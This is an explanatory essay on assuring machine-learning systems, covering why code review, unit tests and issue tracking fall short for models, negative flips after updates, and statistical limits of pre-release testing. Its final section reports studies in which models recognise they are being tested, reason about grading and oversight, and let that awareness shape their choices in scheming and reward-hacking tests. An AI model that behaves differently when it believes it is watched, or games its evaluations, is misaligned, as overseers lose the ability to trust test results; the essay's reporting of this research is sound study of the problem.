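# Assuring learned systems after release: production monitoring, incident reporting and disclosure to users

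## What is software assurance, and what changes when behaviour is learned?

Software assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a program will behave acceptably in its intended use. People need it when they depend on a program whose workings they cannot check for themselves, such as a bank's ledger or the software that calculates their tax. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". NIST's *software assurance (SwA)*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, gives two definitions: a level of confidence that software functions as intended and has no vulnerabilities, and the planned set of activities that make software conform to its requirements. An organisation can complete every planned activity and still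 have weak grounds for the confidence that people relying on the program need.

In software assurance, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on the conditions and period in which it holds. "For the 2027 tax year, the calculator gives every resident employee the correct tax to the nearest penny" is a claim, but "the calculator works" is too vague to be one. An assurance case gives an argument that links the claim to evidence, in a form that an outsider can audit. The evidence may come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits.

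Testing is one source of evidence among several. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes it as generating data about behaviour under stated conditions. Someone still has to argue that those data apply to the conditions of actual use. A program may also pass every test and still do the wrong thing because its specification is wrong. In *Software Assurance Measurement*, Woody and Ellison (2017) therefore recommend measuring requirements, design and construction as well as test results.

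The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary leaves out services that an organisation operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which is how a chatbot reaches its users. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance for AI so that the grounds for confidence must hold throughout the system's lifecycle, while it operates within its defined scope.

### One change to a tax calculator

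Suppose a country taxes income at 20% above an allowance of 10,000, and its legislature raises the allowance to 12,000 from next year. The specification for the change states the new rule and its start date, and gives an example in which someone earning 30,000 will owe 20% of 18,000, or 3,600, instead of 4,000. The specification defines correct behaviour before anyone writes code, and supplies a test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is correct.

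In code review, a colleague reads the programmer's edit to the calculation. The colleague might notice that the new allowance would also apply to late returns for last year, a mistake that testing will miss if nobody has written a test for that case. Code review establishes that a second person understands the change and believes it matches the specification. *Pipeline Quality*, a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, recommends it particularly for faults that testing rarely exposes, such as poor protection of private data.

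The next step is the unit test, which runs one small piece of the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. An income of 12,000 should give no tax, 12,001 should give 0.20, and 30,000 should give 3,600. By themselves, these tests show only that the code is correct for three incomes. But a reviewer can see by reading the code that it branches once, at the allowance, and does the same subtraction and multiplication for every income above it, so a few well-chosen tests support a claim about millions of taxpayers.

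Regression testing reruns the older tests, including last year's returns. Many teams have a continuous integration service do this automatically whenever anyone changes the code. If the tests pass, the change has not broken any behaviour they cover. The team then releases a numbered version to users. The existing evidence of correctness applies to that version because users run the same code that was tested, though the release itself adds no new evidence.

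A month later a customer with two jobs reports that the calculator deducted the allowance twice. A developer enters the same figures into the same version and gets the same wrong answer. The report established that there was a fault, and reproducing it lets the developer trace it to particular lines of code. The developer corrects them and adds the two-job case to the regression tests. Passing the new test is evidence that the fault is gone, and rerunning it on later versions guards against the fault's return.

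Even with all this, software still has defects. Woody and Ellison cite a US average of 0.75 per function point, a unit of delivered functionality. Confidence in software comes from having a written rule to check against, code that people can read, and a way to make corrections last.

### The model and the system around it

Now suppose the same vendor adds a feature that predicts a customer's risk of a tax audit, an example from *From Models to Systems*, another chapter of the textbook. No statute gives the answer. The developers could collect past returns and a record of which ones the authority audited. A training procedure would then adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its outputs fit that record, without anyone writing the rule that connects a return to a risk.

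The model is the fitted function. A learned system is the whole product, including one or more models that shape its behaviour and the ordinary software around them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) also includes the people and processes that operate the system. Model code is often 5% or less of the total code, according to *Production ML systems*, a unit of a Google training course. All the methods used to check the change to the tax calculator still work on the remaining code, but they provide much less evidence about the model, chiefly because there is no written rule to check it against.

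A better model does not guarantee a better system. The travel site Booking.com found that more accurate predictions of customers' preferences did not necessarily raise hotel sales and sometimes lowered them, according to *From Models to Systems*. A system can also be safe when its model is unreliable. The chapter describes a toaster that learns how long to toast bread, with a fixed limit on toasting time and a thermal fuse that prevent a kitchen fire whatever the model predicts. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions deteriorate.

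In a support chatbot, behaviour comes from more places than the parameters. The bank Nubank builds its support agents around bought-in language models, and Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, list what surrounds them:

- written instructions (the prompt) and step-by-step routines;
- reply templates;
- descriptions of the tools the agent may call, for example to track a card or reissue it;
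- a working memory for the conversation.

The bank versions each component separately. Its simplest agent could only retrieve articles from a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a human, so what it could say depended on the articles it found. The serving code, which passes messages between the customer, model and tools, also affects the agent's behaviour.

The parts of a learned system also interact. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data before replying. The prompt had never explicitly told the model to do this, but GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should. Adding one instruction restored the behaviour. At Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, the correct action can change while the model's parameters stay the same. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's operating context as the written procedure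 in force, the available tools and the prompt, and the correct action depends on this context. If a manager revises the refund procedure, the right answer to a customer may change that day.

Responsibility divides along similar lines. The developer builds a model and the deployer puts it to use. For Nubank's agents, OpenAI is the developer and Nubank is the deployer. Keeta became partly its own developer when it trained a model to replace the commercial one it had been renting. One reason for the change was that renting gave Keeta little control over the model's behaviour or update schedule. The user is the customer who types the question. An affected person is anyone the output has consequences for, including users. If a chatbot wrongly accepts that an order never arrived, the courier who delivered it may be blamed without having seen the conversation.

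### One change to a support chatbot

The first update to Keeta's replacement model, V1, is an example of a change produced by training. Keeta made the first version, V0, by training an open model with 31 billion parameters on logged conversations, mostly those of its commercial model, GPT-5.4. V0 began serving part of the live traffic at the end of July 2026.

To collect data for the update, a separate AI model searched V0's live conversations for confirmed failures. Failures caused by a defective procedure or tool went to engineers for ordinary repair. For the others, the inspecting model found the first wrong decision in the conversation and wrote a corrected one. These corrections serve the same purpose as the specification in the tax example, but they show the right decision only at particular moments and leave the model being updated to infer the general rule.

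Training then adjusted the model's parameters to move its decisions at those moments towards the corrected ones. This produces a candidate model but does not establish how it behaves. In a later round, Jiang and colleagues tried two more common training methods on a few hundred repairs. After one, the model issued tool calls continuously. The other taught it to hand conversations to human staff in the first turn, and its pass rate on simulated cases fell from about 95% to 15%.

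Offline evaluation catches such failures by scoring a model on a fixed set of inputs outside the live service. Keeta used the same 559 simulated cases for every version. A language model plays the customer, and a simulated order system holds the records. The agent passes only if it takes the required steps, does nothing forbidden and leaves the records in the right final state, so announcing a refund without issuing one is a failure. V1 passed 93.12% of cases against V0's 93.00%, and the share of cases with a confirmed bad decision fell from 6.42% to 4.35%. A programmer would have to fix a tax calculator that failed one regression test in fifteen, but for the chatbot a similar failure rate was an improvement. The evaluation established only a pass rate on those cases under the procedures then in force.

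Any such score needs ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which someone judges an output. Arithmetic provides it for the calculator. Nubank had to create it by having three operations analysts label each sample, deciding for instance whether a reply was concise. It used the majority vote as ground truth, giving a two-to-one vote the same weight as a unanimous one.

A canary release gives a change to a small share of users first while the team watches for problems. Nubank started each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours even when only a prompt has changed. If no problems appear, the team can rule out failures that are both frequent and visible, but not rare ones. A fault that occurs in one in a thousand conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample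 of 100.

The next step is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the outcomes. Random assignment lets the team attribute a difference to the version, since the weather and the week's promotions affect both groups alike. Keeta compared each version with GPT-5.4, which served other customers over the same period, and measured the share of ratings that were four or five stars. V0 trailed by 4.6 percentage points, and V1, which had done better offline, trailed by 8.0. Most customers never leave a rating, so chance may account for some of that drop, but the offline gain did not carry over. The model did not draw level until the fourth update, which led by 0.3 points, and the fifth led by 1.7. Neither lead is statistically significant, and Jiang and colleagues sensibly read the result as parity. At Nubank, by contrast, offline and online results rose together across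 the variants.

Part of V0's difficulty was distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or relationships a model was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. V0 had learned largely from conversations that GPT-5.4 had steered. Once V0 was in service, its own replies shaped what customers wrote next, and its small errors led it into situations that the logs rarely contained. In the offline cases, it completed 93% of tasks, compared with 79% for the same model before training, but it also made confirmed bad decisions more often. Distribution shift takes several other forms, many of which arise outside the system.

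Full release sends all traffic to the new version. At Keeta, this happens only after a person has approved it. By the company's figures, dropping GPT-5.4 entirely cuts the serving cost per order by 70.5%. But removing the old model also removes the comparison group, so nobody can see how the old model would have handled the same day's customers.

If the new version goes wrong, the team can roll back the live service to an earlier version, which Keeta keeps available. Rollback stops further harm from the update, but it does not locate the fault or recover refunds already paid. If the procedures or tools have changed since then, restoring the old parameters will not restore the old behaviour. Where a programmer would fix the code, the team usually needs another round of data and training, and the result has to go through the whole sequence again.

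Three proposed additions apply after release. Checks in production are measurements that developers and deployers keep making while the system is in live use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gathers methods and open problems in this practice for the US government. Incident reporting means recording events in which a system caused or contributed to harm or crossed a set limit, along with near misses, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Disclosure means telling users and other affected people that a learned system is involved and what its operators know about its reliability.

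## Why do code review, unit tests and issue tracking fall short?

Code review assumes that a reader can tell from the source how the program will behave. Unit tests assume that someone knows the right output, that the program gives the same output every time, and that a tester can check its parts separately. Issue tracking assumes that a fault has a location and that a repair lasts. These assumptions hold well for the tax calculator. In a learned system, they largely hold for the ordinary code but mostly fail for the model.

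### Code review

A colleague who reads the line of code that subtracts the tax allowance can see what the program will do. A trained model, however, is a file of numbers. Keeta's support model has 31 billion of them, and an update can change them all slightly, so a reviewer comparing the old and new files would find billions of small differences and no instructions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wrote in *DeepXplore*, an early framework for testing neural networks, that a network's rules are "mostly unknown even to its developers", who influence them only indirectly through the training data, input features and architecture.

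A reviewer can still read the training code, but that code describes only how the model learns. Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues compared training to compilation, which turns source code into a runnable program. By that analogy, a model's source is its code and training data together, so reviewing the code alone misses much of what determines the model's behaviour.

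Correct training code can produce a bad model. In an example from *Pipeline Quality*, a grocery delivery business retrains a model every day to predict demand, partly from purchased weather data. To cope with short outages at the weather service, the code replaces missing readings with default values. One day the credit-card payments to the service lapse, and it rejects every request. The code then uses defaults for all the weather data, and training continues but produces worse models. Each line does what its author intended, and a reviewer might well have praised the way the code handles outages.

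Even the code and the data together do not determine how a model will behave. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with identical code and data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the random elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. On the usual test the copies scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about ten points apart. Accuracy on the usual test barely predicted accuracy on the pixelated images, so choosing the copy with the best test score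 would not have helped.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples similar to the training data but not used in training. These models may behave differently on other inputs. Misleading training data cause a different problem. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and any model trained to score well on those pictures would tend to do the same. A careful reviewer of the data might notice the ink, but would find no such sign of underspecification, because the same code and data can yield either a good model or a bad one.

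D'Amour and colleagues also found this problem in a model designed for clinical use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They produced ten versions, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability clearly differed between them for the new one. Developers intend such models for places with too few doctors, where they cannot assume that a particular camera will be used.

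These experiments used models that are now old, including an early language model whose reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the seed. Recording the seed helps a team repeat a training run, but it may not be enough because, as Breck and colleagues note, training often runs on several processors at once, which can process the data in an unpredictable order. The overall score may then stay the same from run to run while individual answers change. Breck and colleagues still recommend reviewing and storing every model specification, because a team investigating an incident needs to know exactly which code produced the model.

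### Unit tests

A unit test compares an output with the right answer, so someone has to know that answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. It defines a test oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. An oracle D is sound with respect to the ground truth G if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The survey adds that nobody can know the ground truth in full except in trivial cases.

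Testers need an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, but most of the usual sources work poorly for a model. Tax law is close to a full specification for software that calculates tax, but a model that predicts the risk of an audit has nothing similar. Testers can always look for crashes, which are wrong under any specification, but a model can return a wrong risk score without crashing. They can also compare a new version's output with the previous version's, but this treats the old model's mistakes as correct. If no other oracle is available, a person can judge each output, but that is expensive and sometimes hard. Pei and colleagues observe that even a security professional may be unable to tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

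Comparing a chatbot's reply with a stored answer is nearly useless. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that a question has many acceptable replies and many wrong ones that look just as plausible. They add that an agent can reach the right result through faulty steps, so a correct final answer may not recur. Some parts of the behaviour can still be checked exactly. Keeta's simulated cases, for example, test whether the order records end up in the right state.

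Ordinary software has an oracle problem too. Barr and colleagues say that most testers in industry work without formal specifications and have to check outputs by hand. A tester who doubts the tax calculator's answer can still work out the correct one from the statute, but no statute gives the correct audit-risk score, and even an actual audit would not show that a score of 12% was wrong.

Unit tests also depend on repeatable output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's answer to the same question can therefore pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even if nobody has changed anything. Testers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable piece, as Sheng and Lu (2026) did in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression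 under Version Updates* to make their results reproducible. However, users may be getting a different setting, and a small change in a question's wording can still change the answer. With the randomness left on, the result of a test is a pass rate, which takes many runs to estimate. Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider can also change this rate by updating a hosted model without telling its customers.

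The remaining assumption is that a tester can check the parts separately. Sculley and colleagues found this impossible for models because of what they call entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines all its inputs, so if the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change the weight it gives to every other input. Adding or removing an input, changing a training setting, or changing how developers select data can have the same effect.

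Because of entanglement, improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on each case, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. A developer improves the first model to 85%, but all its remaining errors are on cases that the second model also gets wrong. The majority's accuracy falls to 84%, because two models that fail together outvote the third. A unit test of the first model would show its improvement but miss the drop in the majority's accuracy.

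Sculley and colleagues describe a similar danger in data that one team takes from another. Suppose an input has always been slightly miscalibrated, and the model has learned to compensate. When the other team corrects the input, the model still compensates and its predictions get worse, even though the correction would pass any sensible test that the other team wrote for it.

Their examples came mostly from systems such as advertising and product ranking, but systems built on language models have the same weakness. Many business chatbots search a store of documents, then pass the results to a language model that writes the reply. Badagi and colleagues note that such a chatbot can invent an answer even when the search returns accurate documents and the model writes sound prose. The problem is worse when several agents pass work to one another in ordinary language, because nothing formally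 defines what each message must contain.

### Measuring how much the tests cover

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code that no test has run could contain any fault, so low coverage is a useful warning. For a neural network the measure means little, because nearly every input passes through the same code. Pei and colleagues found that in most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. They proposed measuring neurons instead, the small computing units that make up a network. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input:

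neuron coverage = number of covered neurons ÷ total number of neurons

The single inputs that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

DeepXplore takes an unlabelled input and several networks trained for the same task. It uses the networks' gradients to alter the input step by step, so that more neurons activate and the networks disagree. When they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so the method can find errors without knowing the correct answer. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

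Neuron coverage may not have been the reason these errors were found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults in such studies were more likely found through the deliberate search for inputs that fool a network. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether sets of tests with higher coverage expose more errors. They took two standard methods for altering inputs to fool a network, added a term that pushes more neurons to activate, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, and 33 showed a negative one. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less realistic pictures.

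Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the target when generating tests, though they do not call it useless. They also cite evidence that code coverage may be a poor predictor of how many defects a set of tests will find. Code coverage still has one advantage, because a programmer can read a line that no test has run and work out what would trigger it, whereas an inactive neuron usually has no known purpose.

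Neural Coverage, published in 2023, was meant to improve on earlier measures by dropping the threshold and measuring how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

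The measure's designers had proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

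### Issue tracking

When a developer reproduces the two-job error in the tax calculator, they can trace it to particular lines of code. Breck and colleagues recommend that developers be able to follow a model's calculation step by step on a single example, which can expose a corrupted input. But if the input is sound, the model may do every multiplication and addition correctly and still give a wrong answer. The fault then lies in the combined values of the parameters, not in any single one.

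Developers can sometimes narrow a fault down to one component. If a chatbot retrieves documents before it answers, they can check whether it retrieved the right one. If it did but the model misread the document, they may be able to fix the error by rewording the prompt. If rewording doesn't work, the usual fix is more training, which can also change answers that nobody had complained about.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied these side effects in image classifiers. They call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip. Suppose a model handles 90% of requests correctly and an update raises this to 92%, repairing 5% of requests and breaking 3%. For 100,000 requests the outcome is:

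| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87,000 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Old version wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 92,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |

The announcement would report a gain of two percentage points. But 3,000 requests that used to succeed now fail, and they make up three-eighths of the new version's failures. These new failures may also do more damage than the old ones did, because people and other programs had come to rely on the correct answers. Yan and colleagues say this risk is why companies update trained models only sporadically, even though better ones keep appearing.

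Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the broken requests divided by all requests, which is 3% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the requests the old version got right, which gives 3.3%, so figures are comparable only when they use the same definition. Yan and colleagues also compare their rate with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent, which is 90% × 8% = 7.2% of all requests. The relative rate is 3 ÷ 7.2, or about 42%, so the update broke fewer than half as many requests as expected by chance.

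A new version can get cases wrong that the old one got right, even when the two are equally accurate overall. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one classifier with the other would break about 5.2% of cases. Even replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 broke 3% of cases.

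Training can reduce negative flips, which are examples that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs move away from the old model's, and gave more weight to examples the old model got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed close to 30%. Copying the old model exactly would remove every negative flip but also prevent any improvement. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered the rate to 1.70%, but it took about 16 times as many parameters, which is usually too many for a live service.

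Later work found the same effect in other settings. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates that make a model lose its resistance to deliberately altered inputs in particular cases. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers have also measured flips in language models after version updates and after training on people's preferences between replies.

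Sheng and Lu examined updates within four families of openly available language models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125. Each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% of them every time. In another example, the models had to calculate the weekly income of a teacher who gives 5classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425, but the new one counted only one weekday and answered $2,925.

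It would help if developers could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu found that no signal predicted these best on every task, and that they were not simply the cases on which the old model had been least confident. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky requests back to the old model, but this requires keeping both models in service. Their signals also require access to a model's internal values, which commercial providers do not normally offer. They tested fairly small models and switched off the separate reasoning phase that one of them can run before answering, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

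Teams should still add each repaired case to their regression tests, but a pass is weaker evidence for a model than it was for the tax calculator. A pass on the calculator is evidence about every customer with two jobs, because all their returns run through the corrected lines. A pass on a model is evidence about that one case and an unknown number of similar ones.

### What careful engineering recovers

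Many failures of learned systems have little to do with learning. In another example from *Pipeline Quality*, the training data become too large for the machine, so training stops and the live model slowly goes out of date. In a third, a library update breaks the collection of new orders, and the model retrains every day on the same data. Neither problem causes a visible crash, but an ordinary test of error handling or an alert on the age of the data would catch them. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. But ordinary checks also miss some faults, including one in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that passed both code review and unit tests.

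The ML Test Score lists 28 checks on a system's data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found that no check had been adopted by more than 80% of them. Many of the checks apply established software testing methods to data and training. A team can write down what it expects of the data, for instance that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, and reject records that break the rule. It can run a single training step on random data, which quickly exposes many programming mistakes. It can also train a model to memorise a small dataset, since failure suggests a bug in the code.

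Other checks look for faults that an average hides. Overall accuracy may rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by half, perhaps because some of that country's data went missing. Breck and colleagues recommend scoring important groups of cases separately and blocking a release if the error for any group is too high or has risen too much since the last version. This would catch a cluster of negative flips within one country but miss the same number spread across all countries.

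The rubric dates from 2017 and mainly concerns models that a company trains itself, continuously, on its own data. A company that rents a language model cannot inspect the training data or rerun the training. It can still test its own prompts and document search, measure the model's performance separately for important groups of customers, and keep earlier versions of everything it controls.

Metamorphic testing partly replaces the missing oracle. The tester specifies how two outputs should relate, without needing to know the right answer to either. For example, a driving network should steer in nearly the same direction when an image becomes slightly darker, and a customer who rewords a refund request should get the same decision. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody has labelled the inputs. Barr and colleagues class this as a partial oracle. It can miss errors that are consistent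 across inputs, so a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass the rewording test.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend a wider range of stress tests, each checking a behaviour the application requires. A team could test its eye-disease model on images from several unfamiliar cameras and use the results to choose among versions that score about the same on the usual test. Such tests address underspecification directly, but only for requirements that someone has thought to write down.

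A mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling for small changes to an input. A proof of local robustness shows that a model will give the same answer for a particular picture after any alteration within a fixed limit, such as changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1%. Testing could try only some of those alterations. The proof covers only that picture and others very close to it, and if the model's original answer was wrong, it will be wrong on all of them.

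Proofs about ordinary code are becoming easier to produce now that language models can write them, which should strengthen the evidence for the software around a model. But every proof needs a precisely stated property. A programmer can state that a tax calculator never returns a negative amount, and then try to prove it. For a chatbot, a developer could prove that the surrounding code never pays a refund larger than the order, whatever the model writes, but not that the model's replies are helpful, because nobody has defined a helpful reply that precisely.

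## How much can testing before release show?

Most of what people want from a model cannot be proved, so testers rely on samples. They run the model on many inputs, count the failures and infer how it will behave on inputs they did not try. They can infer little about rare failures, even when the model passes every test.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails in any one conversation with probability p, and a tester runs n conversations. If the conversations are independent, meaning the outcome of one gives no information about the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

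Now suppose the tester does see none. A high failure rate would make that result very unlikely, so the tester can rule out high values of p. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If Keeta's support model had passed all 559 of its simulated cases, the upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 0.54%, or about one conversation in 186.

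A company that wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Suppose it runs them, sees no failures and releases the model to a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is still consistent with the test result, and would produce 1,000 failures a day. The company may not mind if these are clumsy replies, but it has a serious problem if they encourage people to stop taking their medicine.

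A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 474,000 trials to make the same claim. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a model needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 5.8 million, nearly sixty times lower than the rate the company wants to claim.

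Chatbot trials are quick, but trials of a machine that operates in the physical world take longer. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a manufacturer wants to show that its self-driving cars are no worse. The cars must drive 300 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 miles a day, almost three years. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take well over five billion miles, because the manufacturer has to distinguish two similar rates. The same fleet would need more than 45 years to drive that far, and its cars would kill more than forty people in that time.

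Testing before release is even less practical for control software that may fail only once in a billion hours. The software would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which would take 1,000 computers running continuously about 340 years.

Engineers can also read the code of ordinary software, so they did not need 300,000 test returns to check the tax calculator. With a model, they have to rely much more on the number of failures found in testing.

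### When the trials are not what the rule assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, and test sets often contain near-copies. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 questions and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the model fails on either all the wordings of a question or none of them, the 300,000 trials carry only as much information as 3,000. The bound is then 0.1%, a hundred times higher than the 0.001% that 300,000 independent trials would give.

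The tester must also draw the trials from the same mix of conversations that the live service will handle. If the test leaves out a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 live conversations, the model could fail in all conversations of that kind, and its overall failure rate could be 1 in 1,000 even if it passed every trial. More trials of the kinds already tested would not rule this out.

Most safety tests are deliberately unrepresentative. Testers write difficult prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or pick real prompts that have caused trouble before, to see how a model behaves under pressure. This is a sensible way to find serious failures, but it gives little idea of how often users will meet them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared live use at the company with one such test, Challenging Prompts,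 which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden depictions of violence on 16.9% of the relevant test prompts. In live use the rate was more than a thousand times lower, at 13.7 per 100,000 replies.

The test's failure rates did not move in step with the live rates for extremist content or help with violent crime. If they had, it would do little harm that they were too high. For extremist content, the test found no failures in any of four successive models, while the live rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. For help with violent crime, the test failure rate rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

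### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic mix of topics is not enough if the model behaves differently in tests. A model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of that model's work and classify each as real use or a test. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Their reasoning pointed mainly to format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms came from users trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

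A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. They counted explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and instances of what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone will grade the answer.

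| Source of the GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

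The averages combine rates that vary widely between tests. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 96% of runs of one scheming test, which invited it to sabotage a safety evaluation, but in no runs of several others.

Newer models show more evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until recently, but Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they had come close to American models within a few months.

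Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigating program examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judging model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down.

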